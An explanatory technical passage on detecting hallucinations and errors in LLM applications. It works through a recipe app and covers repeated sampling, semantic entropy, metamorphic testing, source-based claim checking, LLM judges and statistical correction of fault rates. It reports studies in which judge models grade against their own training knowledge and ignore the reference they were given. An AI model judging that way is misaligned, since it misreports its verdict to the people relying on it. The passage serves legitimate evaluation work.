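Changing one thing at a time can also miss a fix when two components depend on each other. Suppose the recipe application's prompt includes an instruction to rely on general cooking knowledge. Adding a food safety guide might have no effect because of that instruction, and changing the instruction to "follow the guide" would have no effect if the application doesn't supply one. A developer who tried each change separately would discard both, although together they might fix the rice advice. If single changes fail and there is good reason to expect them to work together, the developer should test the combination too.

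One participant described teams that learned of a problem late in development, launched anyway and never fixed it. A team is more likely to act on a result if it has agreed beforehand which failures would stop a release, such as a single recipe with walnuts for a user who excluded nuts.

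## Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other

A program can find some release-stopping failures without a set of correct answers. It sends the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers contradict each other, which automates a comparison that exploratory testers make by hand. For example, the answers to how long cooked rice keeps on the counter might be an hour, a day and three days.

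Developers can partly work around the lack of an oracle by checking whether a model's answers disagree across repeated runs. The case for trusting agreement depends on how models choose words. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. A model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi will probably give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", so repeated runs will agree. After "John Smith is a", many professions may have similar probabilities, so each run can produce a different one.

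### Repeated sampling

In SelfCheckGPT, the model writes a passage at temperature 0 and then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. The paper tests five ways of comparing them. In one, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports each sentence of the original passage. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. A sentence's score is its average across the samples, so a sentence that no sample supports scores 1.

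Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT detected the false sentences better than methods that use the model's token probabilities, which a provider may not reveal. Current models make far fewer errors, so if a detector's hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, a larger share of the sentences it flags would now be correct.

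Repeated sampling doesn't suit whole recipes. If the original answer is an omelette recipe and the samples are recipes for fried rice and soup, none of the samples supports "Fold the omelette in half", though nothing is wrong with that sentence. Checking a 12-sentence recipe against 20 samples would also take 240 comparisons. The method works better on questions with one answer, such as how long rice keeps.

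### Semantic entropy

Even those answers can differ in wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a program that compares strings would report disagreement where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

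1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge this.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the groups.

If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The researchers' main version also weights each answer by its token probabilities, but simple counting performed about as well. Suppose ten answers about rice fall into three groups:

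| Answer | Count | Share (*p*) | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an hour | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| A day | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Three days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1.0 | **0.90** |

The entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, reached when all ten have different meanings. If all ten answers are "three days", the entropy is zero, the minimum, so the dangerous advice looks as reliable as possible.

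The entropy score describes the question rather than any particular answer, so it would still be 0.90 if six answers had been "three days" and only one "about an hour". SelfCheckGPT scores individual answers. Against the ten samples in the table, "three days" would score 0.9 and "about an hour" 0.4. But its scoring favours the most common answer, so "three days" would get the better score if most of the samples said that.

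Grouping can also go wrong. One question in the paper asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method groups answers only if each implies the other, and the year doesn't imply the full date, so it put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. "Refrigerate within an hour" and "refrigerate within two hours" could cause the same problem.

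Farquhar and colleagues report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less reliable than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to rate wrong answers as more reliable than right ones.

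Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. An AUROC of 0.79 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but the number of false alarms depends on where a team sets the threshold.

For longer texts, the researchers split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. A developer could check recipes the same way. The claim "cooked rice keeps on the counter for three days" becomes "How long does cooked rice keep on the counter?" The choice between omelette and fried rice doesn't become a question because it isn't a factual claim. If all three new answers are "an hour" and the recipe's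 answer is "three days", the entropy is 0.56 and the claim stands out.

### Metamorphic relations

Repeating a question word for word tests only the effect of random sampling. A tester can learn more by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. A metamorphic relation describes that effect, and a tester can check it without knowing the correct output. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives squaring as an example. Whatever the square of 37.2 is, the square of −37.2 must be the same, so a program that returns different results for the two contains a fault.

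T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes four steps. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation.

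The relation can require the outputs to match or to differ in a particular way. For the recipe application, a tester might try these:

| Change to the request | Expected relation | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The same omelette for four people instead of two | Twice as many eggs | The recipe reasonably changes from small omelettes to one large frittata |
| Ingredients in a different order | Same storage advice for rice | One recipe uses all the rice, so it needs no storage advice |
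| "Leftover rice" becomes "rice from yesterday" | Same storage advice | "Yesterday" tells the model how old the rice is |

Each relation can generate many tests. Once the developer has written code to double the servings and compare the number of eggs, that code can run on every egg recipe in the test set. But somebody has to think of each relation, and one that checks only eggs won't catch a wrong amount of rice.

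### MetaQA

MetaQA applies metamorphic relations to factual answers. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, designed it to use only the model under test (this is a different Yang from the one who studied unstated requirements). It works as follows:

1. The model gives a short answer to the question, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
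2. The model writes several restatements with the same meaning, and several statements with the opposite meaning, such as "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball."
3. The model judges each statement separately, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether it is true.
4. Each rejected restatement and each accepted opposite counts as 1, and each "not sure" as 0.5. Everything else counts as 0. The average is the hallucination score, and by default MetaQA flags an answer that scores 0.5 or more.

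Suppose the original answer is that rice keeps on the counter for three days. The model rejects four of the five restatements, which adds 4 points. It accepts two of the five opposite statements, rejects two and is unsure about one, which adds 2.5 points. The score is 6.5 out of 10, or 0.65, so MetaQA flags the answer.

The opposites protect against a model that tends to answer "yes" to any statement. If it answers "yes" to all ten, the restatements add nothing and the opposites add 5 points, for a score of 0.5. MetaQA would then flag the original answer, which a test with only restatements would pass.

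In one of the paper's examples, a model produced the claim that humans typically use about 10% of their brains. Repeated samples mostly contained the same myth, so SelfCheckGPT gave the claim a hallucination score of only 0.2. MetaQA gave it 0.75 because the same model marked restatements of the claim as false. One of the statements meant to contradict the claim was that people typically leave 90% of their brains unused, which means the same thing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such double negations can cause both missed errors and false alarms.

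MetaQA was tested on 1,582 questions and scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations flagged). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. On Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, MetaQA averaged 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT 0.205. (The paper's results table gives slightly different averages, 0.427 and 0.229.) MetaQA flagged only about a third of Mistral's hallucinations. On GPT-4o, MetaQA averaged 0.584 and SelfCheckGPT 0.403. MetaQA caught half of GPT-4o's hallucinations, and about 30% of its flags were false alarms.

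The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which needs varied samples. According to the paper, all models ran at a temperature of 0.1, while the original SelfCheckGPT experiments sampled at 1.0. SelfCheckGPT also used more tokens than MetaQA. With GPT-4o, it used about 18 times as many as the plain answer, compared with about 15 times for MetaQA.

Before the test, the researchers updated the reference answers for 238 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, because many correct answers were missing or out of date. Without those updates, some correct answers would have counted as hallucinations.

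### More than half a million relation tests

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers for a much larger study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. Their tool, LLMORPH, implements 36 of these, including paraphrasing the input, adding an irrelevant sentence and introducing typos.

They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things are connected. On average, the outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

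Three of the researchers then examined a sample of violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. (The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967.) Ambiguous language caused many of the false alarms:

- **The change altered the input too much.** A typing-error rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about its "apitpul".
- **The comparison missed a shared meaning.** The program sometimes treated two different ways of saying that the answer was unknown as a disagreement.
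- **Several answers were right.** Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model can give either relationship.

Running a failed test again doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms. A false alarm can recur because a badly garbled question is still garbled when the test is rerun. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failures nine times. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms appeared in the original run and all nine reruns.

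The tasks had labelled answers, so the researchers could also check whether the model's answer to the source input was right.

| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Source answer correct** | 53% | 11% |
| **Source answer wrong** | 27% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37 of every 100 tests, and the relation was violated in only about 10 of those 37. About a third of the tests that passed had a wrong source answer. Some of those answers were probably acceptable, since the labels allowed only one relationship between Charles I and Charles II, but a pass is still weak evidence that an answer is right. In about 11% of tests, the source answer was correct but the relation was violated. The answer to the changed input was probably wrong in these cases, and an ordinary labelled test would not have included that input.

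Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations specific to their system and track how often those relations are violated. If a recipe application normally produces 90 violations in 500 tests but 130 after a prompt change, the developer has good reason to investigate, even if a third of the violations are false alarms. An unchanged total is less informative, because new faults may have replaced old ones.

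### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement checks can miss an error that a model repeats every time, which is the most serious objection to them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help with such errors, which a model might learn from common misconceptions in its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. They then tested several detectors separately on self-consistent and inconsistent errors, using four models and two sets of questions.

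| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise errors from the numbers a model computes internally. The version in the table was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset used to test it.

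Semantic entropy did so badly partly because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for agreement between samples, which left almost no disagreement to measure. The correct answers did not have to be consistent, which would explain why some scores fell below 0.5. The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative because none of them compares samples.

The researchers also counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 40 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors on a set of questions, and a large one makes 10 of each. The large model makes far fewer errors, but repeated sampling can't detect half of them, compared with a fifth of the small model's.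 The researchers compared sizes within two families from 2024, so their results don't show whether newer training methods have reduced self-consistent errors.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, found a milder effect. They kept only questions on which five samples at temperature 1 largely agreed, whether the answer was right or wrong. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71 with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It did better on them than on the full set in two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

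The number of samples may explain part of the difference. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer will appear in all of five samples about 33% of the time, but in all of 15 samples only 3.5% of the time. The five-sample test therefore lets in more errors that aren't fully consistent, and semantic entropy can still detect some of those. When a developer sees five matching answers, a sixth might well differ.

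Liew and colleagues propose slightly changing the model's numerical representation of the question and measuring how sharply the model's gradients change. Gradients describe how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its output. This method raised AUROC to between 0.70 and 0.78 on the same questions, but it requires access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it with models they can reach only through a provider's interface.

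Rewording the question is easier. For most of the errors in their trivia experiment, Kim and colleagues found at least one rewording or change of settings that produced the correct answer, so a wrong answer that the model repeats under one wording may change under another. A developer could ask about rice in ten ways instead of repeating one question ten times.

Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors based on uncertainty and found that they missed 34% of the errors that no rewording of the prompt corrected. The detectors missed about the same share of errors that rewording did correct, probably because a model can be wrong every time without giving the same wrong answer. But they missed half of the few errors that persisted even when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". Results varied widely between detectors, and the two models tested were small.

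### Comparing answers from different models

A different model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If that figure held for the recipe application's models, a second model's answers would contradict about nine in ten of the errors that repeated sampling can't detect.

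The 9.6% comes from one pair of models, the second five times the size of the first. Other pairs could overlap more, especially on misconceptions that are common in the text both models learned from. A team can measure the overlap for its own pair by collecting questions with known answers, finding those the first model consistently gets wrong, and counting how often the second gives the same wrong answer. It should repeat the measurement when either model changes.

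Even when two models share few errors, comparing their answers can produce many false alarms. Suppose an application makes 1,000 factual claims, of which 50 are self-consistent errors and the rest are right. A second model that repeats 5 of the errors will contradict the other 45. If it also gets 10% of the 950 correct claims wrong, it will contradict those 95 as well. The team then has 140 disagreements to check, and the application is wrong in fewer than a third of them. A disagreement doesn't show which model is right, so someone has to consult a source.

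Tan and colleagues also gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined the result with that of the first model's probe. This raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When they compared four second models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from a different family worked best, but even models with 3 billion parameters helped a little.

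In that comparison, the probe of the larger Llama model scored 0.874 by itself, and adding the first model's probe raised this only to 0.879. This suggests that developers who use a closed model could run an open-weight model alongside it and probe only that one, though they would still need labelled answers to train the probe. Probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other generally did worse, so labels from trivia questions may not be enough for a recipe application.

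### Answers that agree but ignore the request

Agreement checks can also miss output that is consistently off-prompt, because they compare answers with each other and not with what the user asked for. Suppose the recipe application answers every request for a recipe with four paragraphs on where to buy feta. Ten samples will agree, the entropy will be low, and a second model may confirm every statement about feta. Likewise, if the nut exclusion never reaches the model, the recipes may all contain walnuts without contradicting each other.

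Paraphrasing the request doesn't help if the application ignores every version of it. A test that requires the output to change is more useful. A tester can send "Give me a recipe with feta" and "Where can I buy feta?" and require two different kinds of answer. If both return shopping advice, the test fails. To check whether the application excludes nuts when asked, the tester can send 20 requests that exclude them and 20 that don't mention them. If walnuts turn up equally often in both sets, the exclusion probably isn't reaching the model or the model is ignoring it. But the tester could find this fault with half as many runs by searching only the first 20 recipes for walnuts.

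## Checking output against a source or with a second model

A search for walnuts works because the tester knows which word to look for, but a program needs more than a word to check advice about leftover rice. It can compare the advice with a source, meaning the document, retrieved passage or user input that the answer should be consistent with, such as a food safety guide. It can also use a model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output is acceptable. Teams can combine the two by giving the source to the judge. Unlike repeated sampling, a comparison with the guide can catch false advice that the application gives every time.

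### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the developer's guide reads, "Refrigerate cooked rice within one hour. Eat it within a day. Reheat it until it is steaming hot." A recipe ends with, "Refrigerate leftover rice within an hour and it will keep for three days. Reheat it until steaming hot. It also freezes well." A program can check this advice in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that can each be right or wrong separately.
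2. Find the sentences in the guide that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether those sentences support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. Combine the verdicts.

| Claim | Relevant sentence in the guide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerate leftover rice within an hour | "Refrigerate cooked rice within one hour" | Supported |
| Refrigerated rice keeps for three days | "Eat it within a day" | Contradicted |
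| Reheat it until steaming hot | "Reheat it until it is steaming hot" | Supported |
| Cooked rice freezes well | None | Not mentioned |

The guide supports two of the four claims, so the simplest score is 50%. A percentage can hide a serious error in a longer answer, where one dangerous claim among 20 still leaves a score of 95%. A developer could instead fail any recipe that contradicts the guide. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk.

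This procedure tests whether an answer is faithful to the source, and a faithful answer can still be false. If the guide wrongly said that rice keeps for three days on the counter, an answer repeating this dangerous advice would pass. The guide doesn't support the claim about freezing, although the claim is true. Someone therefore has to check the guide and decide what to do with claims it doesn't cover.

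Each step can also introduce errors. If the program keeps "refrigerate within an hour and it will keep for three days" as one claim, the checker may accept all of it because the guide supports the first half. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. In *MedRAGChecker* (2026), researchers inspected the claims that a small model had extracted from 50 biomedical answers. The model merged separate facts in 8 of them and split facts too finely in 12, which did little harm. In 3, it added a claim that the answer didn't contain. The next stage marked these additions as unsupported, which counted the small model's errors against the answers.

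Splitting errors don't always matter much. *VetScore* found splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages, and correcting them changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that good splitting improves results when the checker has evidence matched to each part of a claim, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse and the verdicts on the parts are unreliable.

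The checker doesn't always need to read the whole source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and making the judge cite one for each error it reported reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no increase in missed errors.

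For the third step, a developer can use a language model or a smaller entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorted the errors of a small language model trained for this step. The model sometimes accepted a claim because the claim shared words with the source, missed evidence spread over several sentences, or confused negations and times. It also rejected claims when the source supported most of their parts but not all. A model that makes the first error could accept "eat it within three days" when the source text is "eat it within a day".

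Kumar and colleagues combined an entailment model's outputs into a network linking claims to evidence. On 390 answers, the method found 93% of the marked errors, compared with 92% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it failed on summaries that reworded their sources, flagging 92% of the correct ones. It might work well if the recipe application copies storage advice almost directly from a guide, but badly if the application paraphrases freely.

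### Checking output against the request

If a user asks for a recipe and the model returns four accurate paragraphs about buying feta, the output could pass every step of a source check. To catch irrelevant output like this, a developer can turn the request into separate questions: Is this a recipe? Does it avoid nuts? Does it use only the listed ingredients and permitted basics? Code can answer some of these, and a model judge can answer the rest.

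Some tools give a single relevance score instead. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a set of automatic measures for applications that retrieve documents. The answer relevancy score in the Ragas documentation works backwards from the answer. A model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering, three by default. The program converts these and the user's request into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averages their similarity:

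answer relevancy = (1/*N*) Σ cos(*g*ᵢ, *q*)

Here *q* is the embedding of the request, *g*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*-th generated question and *N* is the number of generated questions. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the feta paragraphs, the model might generate "Where can I buy good feta?", which should be less similar to a recipe request than "What can I cook with eggs, spinach, feta and rice?"

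A good answer can get a low score. Suppose a user asks how long cooked quinoa keeps, the guide doesn't cover quinoa, and the application says so as instructed. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which uses the same method, sets the score to 0 if the model marks the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. The honest answer could therefore score 0, while an invented one such as "three days on the counter" could score close to 1. The Ragas documentation states that the measure doesn't evaluate factual accuracy.

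This check could also miss a violated constraint. If a user excludes nuts and the application returns a spinach omelette with walnuts, the generated question might be "How do I make a spinach and feta omelette?" That question would still be close to the original request.

Individual scores are hard to interpret. In two experiments in *ragR* (2026), people rated every answer fully relevant, but the automatic scores averaged 0.950 and 0.883. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that some of the generated questions were wrong or trivial paraphrases. It also points out that some embeddings give even unrelated sentences a high similarity. A developer can't interpret a score of 0.8 without scores for known good and bad answers from the same application.

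### What a judge needs to see

A judge that reads only the output will miss errors that depend on the source. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An application retrieved three passages and answered that it couldn't determine the cost from them. The researchers showed a judge this answer three times without the passages, and it found no error. When they included the passages, the judge flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

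A larger test in the same October 2026 paper used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, assessed each claim with and without the document. The test measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes, so random guessing scores 0.5.

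The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the weakest judge with the document did much better than the best one without it. A more capable judge may catch an answer that says to leave rice on the counter, but it can't check an answer against what a particular user excluded unless the developer includes the request.

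Adding the source improved the judge by only about one point on long documents (0.689 to 0.700) and made it worse on two sets of translations out of English. Replacing the source with a document belonging to another question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Developers might also give the judge a saved good answer. This helped on questions with one right answer. On news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged many accurate sentences that the reference left out. A saved omelette recipe could likewise lead a judge to reject a good fried rice recipe. The food safety guide is a better source for checking either one.

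All three authors work for the company Hosho. They recorded their predictions before running the tests, but readers can't independently verify the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and the results went in the predicted direction for 50. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The gap between judges with and without the source had better support. It appeared in all 11 parts of LLM-AggreFact, where the judges were scored against human labels.

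### Revising an answer on a judge's advice

Some applications send the judge's criticisms back to the model and prompt it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems and on 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 constraints that a program could check, such as a word limit. In both tests, one version of the judge received only the response, without the instruction or problem.

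| Feedback before one revision | Constraints satisfied | Arithmetic answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84% | 88% |
| Report from a judge that couldn't see the task | 70% | 85% |
| Report from a judge that could see the task | 88% | 86% |
| A bare request to revise | 87% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 91% |

The judge that couldn't see the instruction made the output worse mainly because its reports led the model to break constraints it had already satisfied. After those reports, the model fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When simply asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the share of satisfied constraints fell after each round, from 85% to 73%, 71% and 68%.

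Most developers would show the judge at least the user's message rather than hide the whole task. The researchers ran a follow-up in which the judge saw the request without its constraints, as if those were in the developer's hidden instructions. The share of satisfied constraints still fell by 8 percentage points. In the recipe application, a judge that isn't shown a nut exclusion might suggest adding walnuts for crunch, and the model might add them.

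The bare request ranked the opposite way on arithmetic, where it did more damage than any judge. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check a word limit but has nothing new to consult when it revises a finished calculation. They didn't test this explanation directly.

Even a judge that saw the task didn't help reliably. The reports in the table came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they slightly improved adherence to the constraints but made the arithmetic slightly worse. Reports from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved both. A developer can limit the harm by running the exact checks before and after each revision and keeping the original if the new version fails more of them. For the recipe application, that would include checking again for nuts after a revision meant only to correct the cooking time.

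### When a judge overrides its source

A judge model given the right source may still not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on questions with short reference answers. It replaced each reference answer with a different one and asked the judges to grade responses against the replacement. A response that matched the replacement should have passed, even if the judge's training data supported the original answer.

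The judges often rejected these responses. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when references were swapped at random among answers of the same type. More plausible replacements reduced it from 99.1% to 77.1%. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. This suggests that the judges could follow the grading instructions but gave too much weight to what they had learned in training.

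Stronger instructions to follow the reference helped GPT-4o but didn't solve the problem. Asking it to reason step by step helped when the replacements were plausible, but when they were random, it made accuracy on the science questions fall further. GPT-5 did much better, losing no more than about 3 percentage points in any test. The failure is therefore not inevitable, but a team using an older or cheaper judge could still encounter it.

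Random replacements are an extreme test, since a judge could reasonably reject a reference that names the wrong kind of person for the question. A real conflict is likely to be less obvious. Suppose the food safety guide gives one hour as the limit for refrigerating rice, but the judge's training data mostly gives two. The judge might then accept an answer of "within two hours" despite the guide. The team can test for this by temporarily changing the limit in the guide to 40 minutes and checking whether the verdicts change.

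Overriding a source is occasionally useful, because the source may be wrong. When the judge does this, it should report the conflict with the guide as a separate finding. If it just passes the answer, the team can't tell whether the answer agreed with the guide or the judge ignored the guide.

### From benchmarks to an application's own errors

A detector can also do well on a benchmark because the false answers there are unusually easy to recognise. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had one person answer 212 questions on subjects including medicine, finance and programming from memory, without knowing the answers. Marín paired each invented answer with a correct one of similar length.

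The detectors used embeddings to compare a correct answer and an invented one with the question, and succeeded if the correct answer was closer. On HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, four versions succeeded on 88% to 97% of pairs. They succeeded on only 69% to 78% of the pairs in which a person had written the invented answer, where guessing would give 50%. An entailment model given the question and answer but no source succeeded on 57.5% of the human-written pairs.

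Marín suggests that models leave detectable traces when asked to write false answers. That may partly explain the drop, but a control in the same paper counts against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote false answers to the 212 questions on request, and the embedding detectors succeeded on 73% to 76% of those. The questions, the closer match between true and false answers, or a difference between the two models may explain more of the drop than human authorship does.

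The set is small and comes from one writer, and none of these detectors was a model judge with a source to check against, so the results can't be used to estimate how the recipe application's checker would score. They are still a good reason for the developer to test that checker on recipes that contain the application's own past errors.

Judges can also behave differently with different kinds of output. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), one judge method tended to give correct responses worse hallucination scores than incorrect ones when it assessed output from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Reversing the scores would have improved the results, but a developer would need labelled examples to discover that. The hallucination rate also varied 37-fold between subject areas, which greatly affects what share of a judge's flags are correct.

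### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 5% of 1,000 recipes are faulty, and a judge catches 80% of the faulty recipes (its recall) and passes 90% of the good ones (its specificity).

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty recipes** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Good recipes** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The judge wrongly flags just 10% of good recipes, but good recipes outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1. If half the recipes were faulty, the same judge would raise 450 flags, 400 of them correct. Benchmarks often contain a large share of faulty answers, and Kumar and colleagues deliberately balanced their LLM-AggreFact sample, so the share of correct flags can be far higher on a benchmark than in use.

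The flags are still useful for choosing which recipes people should review, since 40 of the 135 flagged recipes are faulty, compared with about seven in a random sample of the same size. But automatically rejecting every flagged recipe would discard 95 good ones.

A second judge could check the flagged recipes. If it had the same recall and specificity as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would keep about 32 of the 40 correct flags and 10 of the 95 false alarms. Most of the remaining flags would be right, but the two judges would miss 18 faulty recipes instead of 10. If the judges shared mistakes, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

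### Correcting the fault rate with human labels

The judge flags 13.5% of recipes, although only 5% are faulty. A team can correct this if it has labelled enough recipes by hand to estimate the judge's recall and specificity. Let *f* be the true share of faulty recipes. The judge flags 80% of that share and 10% of the rest, so

0.135 = 0.8*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*) = 0.1 + 0.7*f*

Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7 gives *f* = 0.05, the true rate. The general formula is

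estimated fault rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for model judges. The estimator corrects only the total and doesn't identify which 40 flags are right.

The result can be very uncertain if the team has few labels. Suppose the 90% specificity comes from 100 good recipes, and the judge passed 90 of them. The true specificity could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. With those values, the formula gives fault rates from about −6% to 10%. A negative rate is impossible, and the rest of the range is too wide to show whether the application meets a 5% limit. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 labelled examples for each version of a system are too few for a precise corrected result.

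A weak judge makes this worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the denominator, Youden's *J*, before trusting the correction. For the recipe judge, *J* is 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimate by about 1.4 points. If *J* were 0.1, the same error would change it by 10 points. If a judge flags good and faulty recipes equally often, *J* is 0 and no correction is possible.

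The labels must also come from the outputs the team wants to measure. Suppose a new model writes longer recipes, and the judge's specificity falls from 90% to 85%. If the true fault rate drops from 5% to 3%, the judge will flag about 17% of recipes. The formula gives a fault rate of about 10% if the team still uses the old specificity. The team would conclude that the fault rate had doubled when it had actually fallen.

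Fiedler found such a reversal when comparing two models on multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same estimates of recall and specificity for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Measuring recall and specificity separately for each model avoids this bias, but a low *J* still makes the estimate unstable.

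*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, even for one model, the correction goes wrong if difficult items are more common, or count for more, in the data being measured than among the labelled examples. A team that labels only simple omelette recipes will probably overestimate how well its judge handles storage advice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with a fairly accurate classifier, with 87.1% sensitivity (recall) and 96.8% specificity. The paper acknowledges that it applied these rates to pairs of human reviews, although the labelled examples included no such pairs.

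The correction doesn't help if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking agents that carried out transactions found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and on one dataset it reported a defect rate of zero. The paper concludes that this result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. The recipe developer should therefore have people read some of the recipes that the judge passed. Human labels can also be wrong, but the formula treats them as correct.

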